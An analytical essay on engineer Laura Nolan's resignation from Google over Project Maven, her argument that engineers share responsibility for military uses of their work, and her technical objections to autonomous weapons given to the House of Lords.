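# Laura Nolan on software engineers' responsibility and the refusal of military AI work

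## Project Maven and Nolan's resignation from Google, 2017–2018

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who resigned from Google in June 2018 over the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that applied machine learning to drone surveillance video. Her team maintained part of the infrastructure for Google's cloud business, and in late 2017 a colleague told her the team would have to help prepare that infrastructure for classified military work. She had not written any of the software that analysed the video. Since leaving, she has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select targets and use force without a specific human command, and has argued that engineers share responsibility for what others do with their software.

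Nolan worked in Dublin as a site reliability engineer, a software engineer who keeps large computer systems running dependably. She holds a computer science degree from Trinity College Dublin and a master's in software engineering, according to *Laura Nolan*, a biography on the site of ICRAC, a group that works on arms control for robots. Sources disagree about how long she spent at Google. USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, a 2016 conference biography, lists 2013 as her starting year, which fits the "over five years" in her own 2019 byline. Mozilla's 2022 figure of nine years looks like a mistake.

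### The programme and Google's part in it

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to review some of it, first in the campaign against the Islamic State. He told the new team to label data and obtain algorithms, find the computing infrastructure to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

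The team's chief was a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* describes a talk he gave at a conference in 2017. He said that the software would begin with 38 classes of objects and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and in the same talk he spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

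In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, says that Cukor wanted Google from the start. He had no success with DeepMind or Google Brain, the company's research labs, and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017. The contract went through a Virginia firm, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role.

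Google stood to gain more from Maven than the contract itself was worth. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also tied Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI), worth $10 billion over ten years. She reported that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". The certification was the part of the deal that affected Nolan's team.

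### The request to Nolan's team

Nolan was a technical lead in Dublin who often travelled to California, where she made a point of meeting a fellow lead. In late 2017, at Google's San Francisco office, he told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. The job was to build air-gapped data centres, in which computers have no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. She asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, and the answer was Project Maven. She gave this account to Mozilla (2022). In Mozilla's podcast *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), she said she felt lucky that he had been honest with her, since he could have passed the work off as a reliability improvement.

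In *Laura*, a statement for Stop Killer Robots, the campaign she later joined, Nolan says her task was to help obtain a higher security certification for Google's cloud so that Maven could run there instead of on the Defense Department's own machines. She writes, "I could not work on this, no matter how indirectly."

There is good independent evidence that Google wanted the air gap built. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which drew on four current and former employees, reports that nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build it early in 2018. Google then held a "Moderate" federal security rating, while Amazon and Microsoft held "High" ratings, which let them store sensitive or classified data. Without an air gap, Google stood to lose parts of JEDI. According to one source, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive,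 said after the engineers objected that the feature would be postponed. Another source said the group had managed to reduce its scope. The sources declined to name the nine engineers, so the report supports Nolan's description of the work but does not place her in the group.

### How cloud infrastructure connects to targeting

A "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding and identifying a target to attacking it. In a 2019 article for the International Business Times, Nolan lists the steps as "target identification, force dispatch, and destruction". Maven belonged at the beginning of the sequence. After a drone films an area, software flags people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. An analyst then reviews what the software has flagged, and the analyst's conclusions can inform a decision about whom or what to strike.

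The software needs large numbers of graphics processors to train its algorithms, storage for the video, and people to keep the service running. The government will not put classified material on a cloud that lacks the right certification, but an air-gapped, certified data centre would have met that requirement. The image recognition code would have been the same wherever it ran. Nolan's team could supply a place for Google to run it on secret data, with Google's engineers keeping it running.

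Some press reports are unclear about Nolan's role in Maven. A 2019 interview in The Guardian, which the Lebanese Ministry of Information reprinted as *Ex-Google worker fears ‘killer robots’ could cause mass atrocities*, says Google recruited Nolan to Maven and asked her and others to build a system that could tell people from objects. But in the same interview Nolan said her expertise was in keeping systems running, "and this is what I was supposed to help Maven with". She did not work directly on the video recognition but "realised that I was still part of the kill chain".

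Work's founding memo supports the link Nolan draws, since it made infrastructure one of Maven's three jobs. But her statement implies that Maven could have run on the Defense Department's machines, so a refusal by her team might have delayed the programme or made it clumsier but probably would not have stopped it. Bloomberg also judged that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that Google could easily find other engineers to build it.

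Google came to treat computing power and image recognition as separate matters. In March 2019, as its Maven contract ran out, Google executive Kent Walker told staff that another company would take over the work and would use Google's "basic compute service" for some of it. Google's internal ethics review had approved this, The Intercept (2019) reported. Nolan had heard this reasoning before from colleagues, who told her that Google should aim for a "value neutral" cloud platform and let customers do more or less as they wished with it.

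### What the software was for

Nolan told Mozilla that the system Google was helping to build would go well beyond flagging objects and track every individual in an area in close to real time, recording which buildings they entered and who visited them. She said there was talk of an interface that would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. She thought this especially intrusive in places where there was no active war.

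Google's public description was much narrower. When the story broke, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by The Intercept (2018) that the software picked out images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, assured employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Nolan recalled that executives inside the company mostly presented the work as support for US troops.

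Google's own correspondence supports much of what she describes. Emails from Google managers, which Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised, describe a "Google-earth-like" tool in which users would click on a building and "see everything associated with it". The tool would also monitor vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city. According to Manson's history, Cukor hoped for a kind of "Google Earth for war". Nolan spoke four years after those emails became public and may have had them in mind, but the timeline of a household's contacts appears only in her account. The emails also describe a pitch, whereas an internal schedule from the period, which The Intercept obtained with the sales emails, gives the initial focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking", with harder uses under consideration.

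Greene's and Nolan's descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Greene's assurances concerned flying and firing, at the end of the kill chain, while Nolan objected to Maven's role at the beginning, where targets are chosen. A system can help choose targets even if it sends every image to a human reviewer. Manson says that people at the time publicly denied that Maven had anything to do with targeting, but that her reporting shows targeting was the intention.

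### The letter and the resignations

Before resigning, Nolan took her objections to "pretty much every senior person I could", she told Mozilla. She could not discuss the matter with anyone outside the company, and colleagues she spoke to often refused to believe it. Most staff outside the cloud unit learned of the contract only in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. According to the AI Now Institute, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones called attention to it in an internal blog post. Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March.

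Employees then wrote an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which Nolan signed. The letter, printed in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". It asks Google to end Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology. The signatories wrote that Greene's assurances that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use it for those tasks once it had it. Greene debated the point with Meredith Whittaker, the Google researcher whom Nolan credits with much of the organising, in three sessions held on one day for staff in different regions. In an extract in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within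 Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), Greene insisted that Maven was not an offensive use of AI, and Whittaker replied that it was hard to draw such a line.

About 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April. By mid-May, Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Nolan resigned later and is not included in that dozen. By June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, which Bloomberg put at roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter of support.

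On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to attendees cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019.

### The AI principles and Nolan's departure

Pichai published a set of AI principles on 7 June, as Fortune (2018) reported the same day. Most of the document consists of seven general aims, such as safety and social benefit. The part that mattered to the Maven dispute is a list of four kinds of AI that Google said it would not design or deploy:

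- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technologies that collect or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for purposes that breach widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

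Google added that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It would also consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. Under that distinction, Google could still provide basic computing, which it later allowed Maven's new contractor to use.

Nolan left that month. By then Google had promised to let Maven lapse and to stay out of weapons, which was most of what the protesters had asked for. In the 2022 interview with Mozilla, she said she left because of the surveillance clause, which she called "the last straw for me." Although Google had worded the clause as a prohibition, she read it as permission. No treaty or common rule limits surveillance, she argued, so accepted norms amount to whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United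 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) choose to do. She concluded that Google was still very willing to do this kind of work, and she thought she could speak about it more freely from outside the company.

Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who helped write the academics' letter, made much the same complaint at the time. He said in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that the norms on espionage and drone surveillance are "all contested". Nolan's reading is perhaps a little too harsh, since the fourth item on the list, on international law and human rights, could also rule out some surveillance, although Google kept the job of interpreting that item too.

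She had sounded more satisfied three years earlier, when she wrote in the International Business Times in 2019 that objections like hers had led Google to cancel the project and adopt "one of the only explicit guidelines in big tech" against developing weapons. "Cancel" is too strong, since the contract ran its full term. Her article was an appeal to other companies. A survey by the peace organisation PAX had just found that Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had no comprehensive policy against the use of their technology in killer robots, and Google compared well with them.

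The two verdicts do not conflict, because they concern different clauses. Workers won a limit on weapons, but the limit on surveillance was too loose to keep her at the company. She later changed her mind about how much the limit on weapons was worth. In 2022 she called the weapon "the tip of the spear" and said that the surveillance and analysis behind it were the part that interested Google. On that view, a company could keep its promise about weapons and still do most of what she had objected to in Maven. Google removed the promise from its public website in February 2025, as the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

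## The case that engineers share responsibility, 2018–2022

Nolan made her case for refusing military work in pieces, in interviews, articles and talks over about four years. Together they make an argument with four steps:

1. People whose work supports killing only indirectly still contribute to it. In October 2018 Nolan said in The New York Times' *Tech Workers Now Want to Know* (2018) that if Google was doing something she found "ethically unacceptable, then I was contributing to it". In September 2019 she told The Guardian, in a passage that My TechDecisions quotes, that her part in Maven would "ultimately lead to more people being targeted and killed".
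2. Engineers often cannot see what their work contributes to. Most engineers at Google would find it "very difficult" to be sure, she said in October 2018. In a 2019 interview, The Irish Times' *'Killer robots' are not science fiction*, she asked how anyone working on complex infrastructure at such a company could guarantee that none of it served military ends. "I don't think you can," she said.
3. Engineers should therefore ask what their work is for, and employers should tell them. She put the demand to employers in her 2019 article for the International Business Times. In 2022 she told Mozilla that she encouraged developers to question what companies are doing and what might come of it.
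4. An engineer who judges the use to be wrong may refuse the work, leave, and speak about it publicly. In the same 2022 interview she called walking away "a perfectly reasonable thing to do".

### What engineers can see

Good evidence supports the claim that engineers often do not know what they are building. The New York Times article also covers Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who worked on languages in search. He did not think his research had anything to do with Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, until he noticed Chinese on his project's list of languages. At Clarifai, a New York start-up that also had a Maven contract, eight engineers and researchers worked in a room with paper over the windows. They did not fully realise what the project was, according to three people who knew about it. A Clarifai spokesman said the company had briefed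 the team at the start.

Shared infrastructure makes it even harder for engineers to know what their work is used for. Google's storage system, Colossus, serves Search, Maps and Gmail, so the people who maintain it work on all three.

Nolan's claim about contribution is more open to dispute, partly because she has made it in both a narrow and a broad form. The narrow claim is that she would have contributed to Maven by helping to build the data centres it was to run in. The broad claim, which she called her "personal feeling", is that people contribute to whatever their organisation does. This would include Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on using AI to make the electricity grid more efficient. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she came to describe this work as "building the nice face of the devil", because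 of Google's cloud contract with Israel. Her complaint was that good works made the company look better than it was. If improving a company's image is enough to make someone a contributor, almost everyone who works at a large company would be one.

Data Ethics Club, a discussion group that took up Nolan's case in March 2023, asked whether we should blame the inventors of the wheel for tanks. Some members proposed that people have some responsibility for harm they could reasonably foresee, but none for harm they could not have conceived of. Nolan would have shared responsibility for Maven under this test because a colleague had told her what the data centres were for, while a Google engineer who had never heard of Maven probably would not. However, the test lets people escape responsibility by deliberately not asking what their work is for.

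### Moral distance

Nolan addresses this problem in her 2020 slides, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Distance*. Moral distance is the separation between people and those their work harms, which makes it easier to take part in the harm. She draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* that genocide can involve large numbers of people who never consciously face a moral choice. Bauman named three things that weaken people's inhibitions against atrocity: someone in authority approves the violence, rules and fixed roles make it routine, and the victims come to seem less than human. An engineer told to build a more secure data centre would see only routine work.

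Nolan also quotes Edwin Black on IBM's business with Nazi Germany. IBM leased its machines instead of selling them, serviced them on site, and designed each series of punch cards for the information the Nazis wanted. She follows this directly with Google's statement that it was supplying open source tools for object recognition. The comparison fairly answers anyone who thinks a company can design and maintain a system for a customer and remain a bystander. It is much less useful for judging Maven, because people disagree about whether Google's customer was doing wrong, and there is no such disagreement about IBM's.

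In *No Dehumanising Tech*, an essay written during the pandemic, Nolan applied the same idea to civilian software. Managers judge engineers on whether the code works and is fast, and are far from the people it affects, while front-line staff find it easiest to do what the software recommends. She gives the example of a risk assessment tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement which, after a change in 2017, recommended detention for every undocumented immigrant. Officers could override it, but few did, and detentions rose sharply. She writes that responsibility in such an organisation is "thoroughly diffused".

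### What she calls a duty

Nolan describes some acts as duties and others as reasonable. In *No Dehumanising Tech* she writes that engineers have "an obligation to understand and to mitigate the negative impacts" of the systems they build, and not to build systems that "harm and dehumanise". In her statement for Stop Killer Robots she says she has "a professional responsibility to speak out", but there she is explaining her own choice. She has not said that engineers must resign. In 2022 she said only that it is reasonable to leave and important that "we all do what we can".

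Nolan may not be able to separate a strict duty to refrain from building harmful systems from a duty to quit. She told The Irish Times that it is very hard to work at a big cloud company and avoid the parts that serve the military. If she is right, engineers might have to quit to fulfil the first duty. She could avoid this conclusion by limiting that duty to systems that engineers knowingly help to build, which would cover the air-gapped data centres but not every job at Google.

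She was more cautious in front of other engineers. On 14 June 2019 she gave a talk on professional ethics with Theo Schlossnagle, an engineer and entrepreneur, at a conference for site reliability engineers. Schlossnagle and Nolan (2019) begin their slides, *The Virtuous SRE*, by saying that the talk is not about telling people what to do or think, or trying to change their values. They introduce virtue ethics, rule-based ethics and consequentialism without choosing between them. But they end with the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, which refers to an obligation to use one's skills for the benefit of society.

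The slides also cite a 2018 survey of developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 80 per cent thought they had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code, but only 20 per cent felt ultimately responsible for unethical code they had written. About 40 per cent would write such code if asked, and most of those said it would depend. Schlossnagle and Nolan took that answer to mean "we would do it but we would feel bad", which seems uncharitable, since the decision might depend on the code.

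For engineers who want to object, they recommend guidelines from the IEEE, an engineering association: catch problems early, establish a clear technical case, be impersonal, and use the organisation's own procedures for disputes. This advice is sensible for someone who has found a fault, but less helpful to someone who expects the system to work and objects to its purpose. Nolan told Stop Killer Robots that her own reaction to Maven was "immediate and visceral".

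### The HoloLens example

Nolan's 2019 article in the International Business Times shows how an engineer can lose the chance to refuse. She writes that Microsoft designed the HoloLens, an augmented reality headset, for gamers, technicians and doctors. More than 50,000 people bought one for $3,000, and their feedback helped improve it. Microsoft then took on a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with 100,000 headsets, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella defends controversial $480M HoloLens U.S. Army contract*. An open letter from employees, reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019), quotes a passage that gives "increased lethality" as one aim of the contract.

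By then the engineers had built the headset and customers had bought it and suggested improvements, and neither group could withdraw its contribution. Nearly 100 employees signed the letter, which called on Microsoft to cancel the contract. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. Microsoft had already offered to help objectors move to other teams, but a transfer would only have spared them future work on the Army's version. With dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, people can refuse a use only if they know about it, and the military use may appear after they have finished the work.

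The example is a little less clear-cut than Nolan makes it. According to Opinio Juris, Microsoft was developing new technology for the Army as well as selling it an existing product. Engineers on the Army version could still refuse if Microsoft told them what it was for. Disclosure might not have helped those who built the original, since Microsoft could not have told them about the sale if it had not yet thought of it. The customers have a weaker complaint than the engineers because they received the headset they paid for.

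### Her demands on employers

Perhaps for this reason, Nolan asked for more than disclosure. In the same article she made three main demands of technology companies:

- They must make sure employees know when they are working on technology for military applications.
- Their contracts should contain strong stipulations about how customers may use the technology.
- They should make audits a mandatory condition, so that they know how and in what context customers are using it.

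Nolan wrote that contract terms and audits were "the only way to guarantee" that a company's algorithms would not end up in a killer robot. But they can't be expected to guarantee this, because if the customer runs the software on classified systems, only people with clearance can audit it, and they may not be free to tell anyone else at the company what they find.

Google's leaders argued against full disclosure. When Poulson asked Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, about Dragonfly in 2018, Dean showed him a draft email saying that Google "won't and shouldn't provide 100 percent transparency to every Googler", citing customer confidentiality and product teams' freedom to innovate. Poulson quit the next day. Sundar Pichai had told staff that August that being fully transparent while teams were still exploring an idea "can cause issues". These are decent reasons to keep a customer's plans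 or an early prototype confidential, but not to let engineers work on a military project without knowing it is one. Clarifai's spokesman said that two people who chose not to work on Maven moved to other projects. If so, Clarifai managed to tell its staff about the project and let them choose.

Nolan did not think companies' own principles were enough. In January 2019 she gave a talk in Dublin titled "Codes of Ethics in Technology: Necessary But Not Sufficient". The announcement, Tog's *Monday January 21* (2019), asks whether principles make any difference "without mechanisms for accountability". By 2022 she was calling for explicit rules and laws on autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy.

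### Organising in Dublin

According to her ICRAC biography, Nolan founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin in 2018 for technology workers concerned about the ethics of their industry and their own work. That November she spoke at a campaign briefing for delegates to United Nations weapons talks. Just before the meeting, she published an article in the Financial Times, which Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers* describes as an account of the "groundswell of dissent" among thousands of employees at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere who opposed projects and personnel decisions they considered unethical.

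She promoted the group at a meeting of network engineers in Dublin in February 2019. According to an attendee's notes, *INOG::12* (2019), she argued that engineering has a tradition of putting the public good above the employer's interest when the two conflict. Her example was Greyball, an Uber project that began as a way to protect drivers from attack and became a way to get round transport regulations. Greyball suggests that checking a project's purpose only at the start may not be enough. She also advised the audience to consider joining a union, and said that Unite had offered to start a branch for the tech sector if 50 people joined.

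### Neutral platforms

The colleagues who wanted Google's cloud to be "value neutral" told Nolan that the company's values were not relevant. Schlossnagle and Nolan answer the general idea of value neutrality by quoting the critic Neil Postman, who wrote that every technology has a built-in predisposition towards certain uses. This reply is weak for cloud computing, which customers buy because they can use it for almost anything.

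The work itself gave Nolan a better answer. Google wanted the air-gapped data centres to win customers with classified data, so they were hardly neutral. Neutrality can also commit a supplier to a particular customer, if the supplier agrees in advance not to act on any objection it later has. For example, Breese reports that Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, bars both companies from shutting down their services there or denying them to particular government entities.

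### Lives saved

Diane Greene of Google Cloud said of Maven that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Nolan quotes this in her 2020 slides and adds, "It'll save lives, they said." Her reply draws on two writers on modern warfare. Bruce Cronin argues that accurate weapons encourage commanders to attack targets deep inside civilian areas, and that Western states transfer risk from their own soldiers to civilians. Hugh Gusterson writes that US drone strikes in Waziristan, Pakistan, killed substantial numbers of civilians despite claims of very low casualties, and that drone operators relaxed their practices over time. Nolan told Mozilla about a 2012 report that people in one part of Pakistan were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals when drones were overhead.

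These are good reasons to doubt that better targeting will automatically save lives, but they do not show that Maven led to more deaths, and the 2012 report predates the programme by five years. Opinio Juris condemns the HoloLens contract but allows that the headset might help soldiers tell combatants from civilians. If it did, a successful refusal could leave some civilians worse off. Someone who refuses would have to accept that possibility or argue, as Cronin does, that commanders would use the extra accuracy to attack more targets.

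### Elected governments

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the HoloLens contract in February 2019 by saying the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". In an interview cited in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019), he said the issue was not what 100 people wanted but being "a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy". Brad Smith, the company's president, had written in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the United States should have "the nation's best technology". Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) quotes his argument that nobody could expect wise decisions about military AI if those who knew the technology best were to "withdraw from the conversation".

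This argument has some merit. Engineers have no mandate to set defence policy, and when thousands of them demand that a company cancel a contract, they can seem to be claiming one. But an engineer who only declines to do the work herself is not claiming a say in policy. A democracy can decide to build a weapon without obliging any particular engineer to help, and Microsoft accepted this when it offered transfers. Smith also acknowledged that some employees were citizens of other countries. Nadella's "we" did not include Nolan, an Irish engineer working in Dublin.

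Opinio Juris adds that selling to a democracy does not remove the need to think about how it will use the product. Robert Oppenheimer told doubting scientists on the Manhattan Project that the use of the atomic bomb was a matter for statesmen, and later regretted his part in it. As for Smith's worry about withdrawal, Nolan was briefing diplomats within six months of leaving Google, though she did give up whatever influence she had over what the company built.

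### Who can afford to leave

Yves Moreau, an engineering professor who appears with Nolan in Mozilla's podcast, says tech people have "a quite amazing superpower": they can walk out of the door and find another job. Nolan was working at Slack by June 2019, according to *Ethics in SRE* (2019), the conference page for her talk with Schlossnagle. Other tech workers are less free to leave. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 people organising tech workers in the United States, links the push for unions to the growing insecurity of tech jobs. Abdalla writes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that employers have also increased retaliation against workers who protest.

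Nolan says only that leaving is reasonable, not that everyone has a duty to resign, so she can accept that many people cannot afford to. Those who stay can still ask what their work is for. A union would make asking safer, though she and Schlossnagle said only that unions "may be part of the solution". Her stronger claim, that engineers are obliged to refrain from building harmful systems, is harder to defend, because people who cannot afford to resign can also lose their jobs for refusing an assignment.

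### If someone else will do the work

Members of Data Ethics Club, who were sympathetic to Nolan, worried that an engineer who leaves a project allows it to "go ahead anyway". They thought talking to colleagues might achieve more. Another company did take over Google's work on Maven, and Nolan does not claim she could have prevented it. She told Mozilla in 2022 that "no one individual has the power to stop a large corporation", but said she had "the power to walk away and not contribute to it".

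Nolan's remark shifts the argument from the consequences of refusing to complicity, meaning whether she herself takes part in something wrong. For a consequentialist, a refusal matters only as much as the difference it makes. If Google can replace the engineer in a month, that difference is close to nothing, and it may be negative if the replacement has fewer scruples. If the question is complicity, it doesn't matter that someone else is willing to do the work, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because the gang had another driver available.

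Nolan still cares about results. In 2019 she wrote that pressure from employees and consumers could stop the move towards autonomous weapons, and when Stop Killer Robots asked whether individuals can make a difference, she answered "Absolutely". One resignation may have no effect, even if thousands of signatures do. She left Google partly to speak more freely.

An argument from complicity can lead people to leave when they would do more good by staying. The Google engineers who refused to build the air gap reportedly reduced its scope, which they could do only because they still worked there. Nolan herself spent months objecting inside the company before she resigned. She told The Irish Times that people who protest from inside a company may eventually decide that their protest is not working.

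The complicity argument also depends on the work being wrong. It is a good answer to people who say that someone else will do the job, but Greene and Nadella thought the work was worth doing. To answer them, Nolan has to show that the military use itself is wrong.

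## What engineers know about autonomous weapons, 2019–2025

Nolan thinks software engineers have a particular duty to speak about autonomous weapons because they know how software goes wrong. In her statement for Stop Killer Robots, she explains this "professional responsibility" by saying that software is good at routine work but very poor at anything ambiguous. She adds that big technology companies often oversell their products. Her example is Tesla's "Autopilot", which she calls a very sophisticated cruise control with the name of a self-driving system. Germany and California both asked Tesla to rename it.

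An engineer can fulfil this duty without resigning, whether or not she helped build the weapon. But the duty extends only to matters within her expertise. Nolan's work on large computer systems qualifies her to say whether a weapon is likely to behave as its makers intend, but gives her no special authority on whether it is wrong to let a machine kill.

Nolan has twice made the technical case against autonomous weapons at length. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* (2019), she accepted the ethical, political and legal objections and added technological ones. On 29 June 2023 she gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), also includes evidence from Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who works with the same campaign as Nolan, and Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at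 Southampton.

### Why testing cannot cover everything

Nolan wrote in 2019 that all software has bugs and that testing cannot find them all. A program's "state" is the set of values its variables hold at a given moment, and it changes as the program runs. Each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. A program with 30 independent on/off variables has 2 to the power of 30 states, or about 1.07 billion. At a thousand tests a second, an engineer could test them all in about 12 days. With 60 variables, it would take more than 36 million years, and real programs have far more than 60. Engineers cope by restarting a program and testing it from a known state, but a weapon that has been running for hours may be in a state nobody has tested.

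Reliable software may still be possible. Many of a program's states behave alike, and engineers can sometimes prove that it has some property in every state without running it. Nolan accepts that methods exist for building safety-critical software. Leveson (2019), a safety engineer at MIT, agrees in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that engineers cannot exhaustively test modern systems, but she also points to the Space Shuttle's on-board software, which had very few errors in flight.

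The bigger difficulty is that engineers can't test a system or prove it correct without defining correct behaviour, and nobody has a precise definition for telling a fighter from a civilian. Nolan asked in 2019 how a machine would distinguish an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits, according to Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*.

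### Deception and unfamiliar settings

Image recognition software learns from labelled examples. It finds patterns of pixels that go with each label, then gives a new image the label that fits best. These patterns may not be the features a person would look for, so a barely noticeable change to an image can change its label. The software may also label an image with high confidence even if it is unlike anything in the training examples.

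An enemy has good reason to cause both kinds of error. Nolan wrote that AI is poorly suited to war because war is full of deception and constant changes in tactics. Hacking adds to the danger because nobody directly controls an autonomous weapon, and attackers might change its behaviour without anyone noticing at first.

More training data would help, but Nolan told the Lords that sizeable combat datasets hardly exist, that armies keep theirs private, and that collecting more is hard because wars are, fortunately, rare. The rarity of war also makes testing difficult. "You don't have a war scenario on demand", she said in early 2020 in The Irish Times' *Rise of the killer robots*.

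### The training flight

The best example in Nolan's evidence involves no AI. Two navy pilots were carrying out an exercise while flying aircraft to another base. One loaded a dummy missile, selected its tube and fired. The aircraft had a simple automatic system that switched to another tube if the chosen one was blocked, so it fired a live missile.

Nolan said she had heard the story from Leveson, whose written version is slightly different. In that version, an antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, and the software switched to a live missile in a better position, which apparently nobody knew it could do. Leveson gives no date and does not say whether anyone was hurt, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often such incidents happen.

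Nothing on the aircraft had broken. The pilot followed instructions, and the software did what its designers intended, which would have helped in combat, but it had no information that this was an exercise. Leveson thinks accidents of this kind are now as likely as those caused by a failed part. She also cites the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook normal signals from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines too early.

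A designer could add an "exercise" setting to the aircraft, but would have to think of the problem first. Nolan told the committee that people adjust to their circumstances without a script, whereas someone has to work out in advance what an autonomous system should do in each context. She therefore wanted policy to cover autonomy and not only AI, a term whose meaning had shifted during her career. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a radar signal to attack, hardly uses AI, and an anti-personnel mine uses none.

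### Automation bias and bored supervisors

Nolan has two objections to relying on human approval of a machine's proposals as a safeguard. One is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. In 2019 she noted that investigators had cited operators' overconfidence in the Patriot missile system as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. British policy in 2023 referred to reducing or eliminating automation bias, but she told the Lords that eliminating it was "probably a pipe dream".

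Nolan then offered herself as an example. The week before, she had accepted a change ChatGPT suggested when reviewing her code, and it introduced a bug. The incident was small, but she had been programming for about 25 years and was well aware of automation bias. An officer approving strikes would probably know less about the software and have less time to check it.

Her other objection is that people are "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", especially when the machine is usually right. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand, its supervisor has to stay alert through hundreds of correct decisions to catch it, which Nolan called among the most boring things anyone could ask a person to do. People can therefore become worse supervisors as the machine becomes more reliable. She recommended giving them an active part in the work.

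Nolan, who was studying human factors at Lund University at the time, described a related idea on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud. Engineers can build a "prosthesis", which does the work and hides the details, or an "amplifier", which lets people do more while still seeing what is going on. She thought the software industry mostly built prostheses. A targeting system that shows an officer a name and an "approve" button would also be a prosthesis.

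This is why the campaign asks for "meaningful human control", under which people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The British government preferred "context-appropriate human involvement". Yusef objected that the phrase leaves open which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate and how anyone could verify it. Nolan welcomed the government's attention to limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. She also wanted it to consider whether civilians are nearby and whether anyone has tested the weapon in similar conditions.

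### Why a weapon cannot judge proportionality

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lord Browne of Ladyton asked the witnesses whether an algorithm could make that judgment. Nolan said this was "absolutely impossible" for a weapon in the field, because the judgment requires knowing the military value of the strike. That value depends on the wider strategy. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal the day before an enemy column is due to cross it and very little the day after, although the bridge looks the same on camera both days.

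The weapon cannot assess the military gain from an attack, while the commander, who knows the strategy, cannot foresee the harm. One of the draft articles that Britain had co-sponsored at the UN expects commanders to anticipate whether the damage will be excessive. Commenting on the draft, Nolan said they can hardly do so if the weapon chooses the exact target, time and place.

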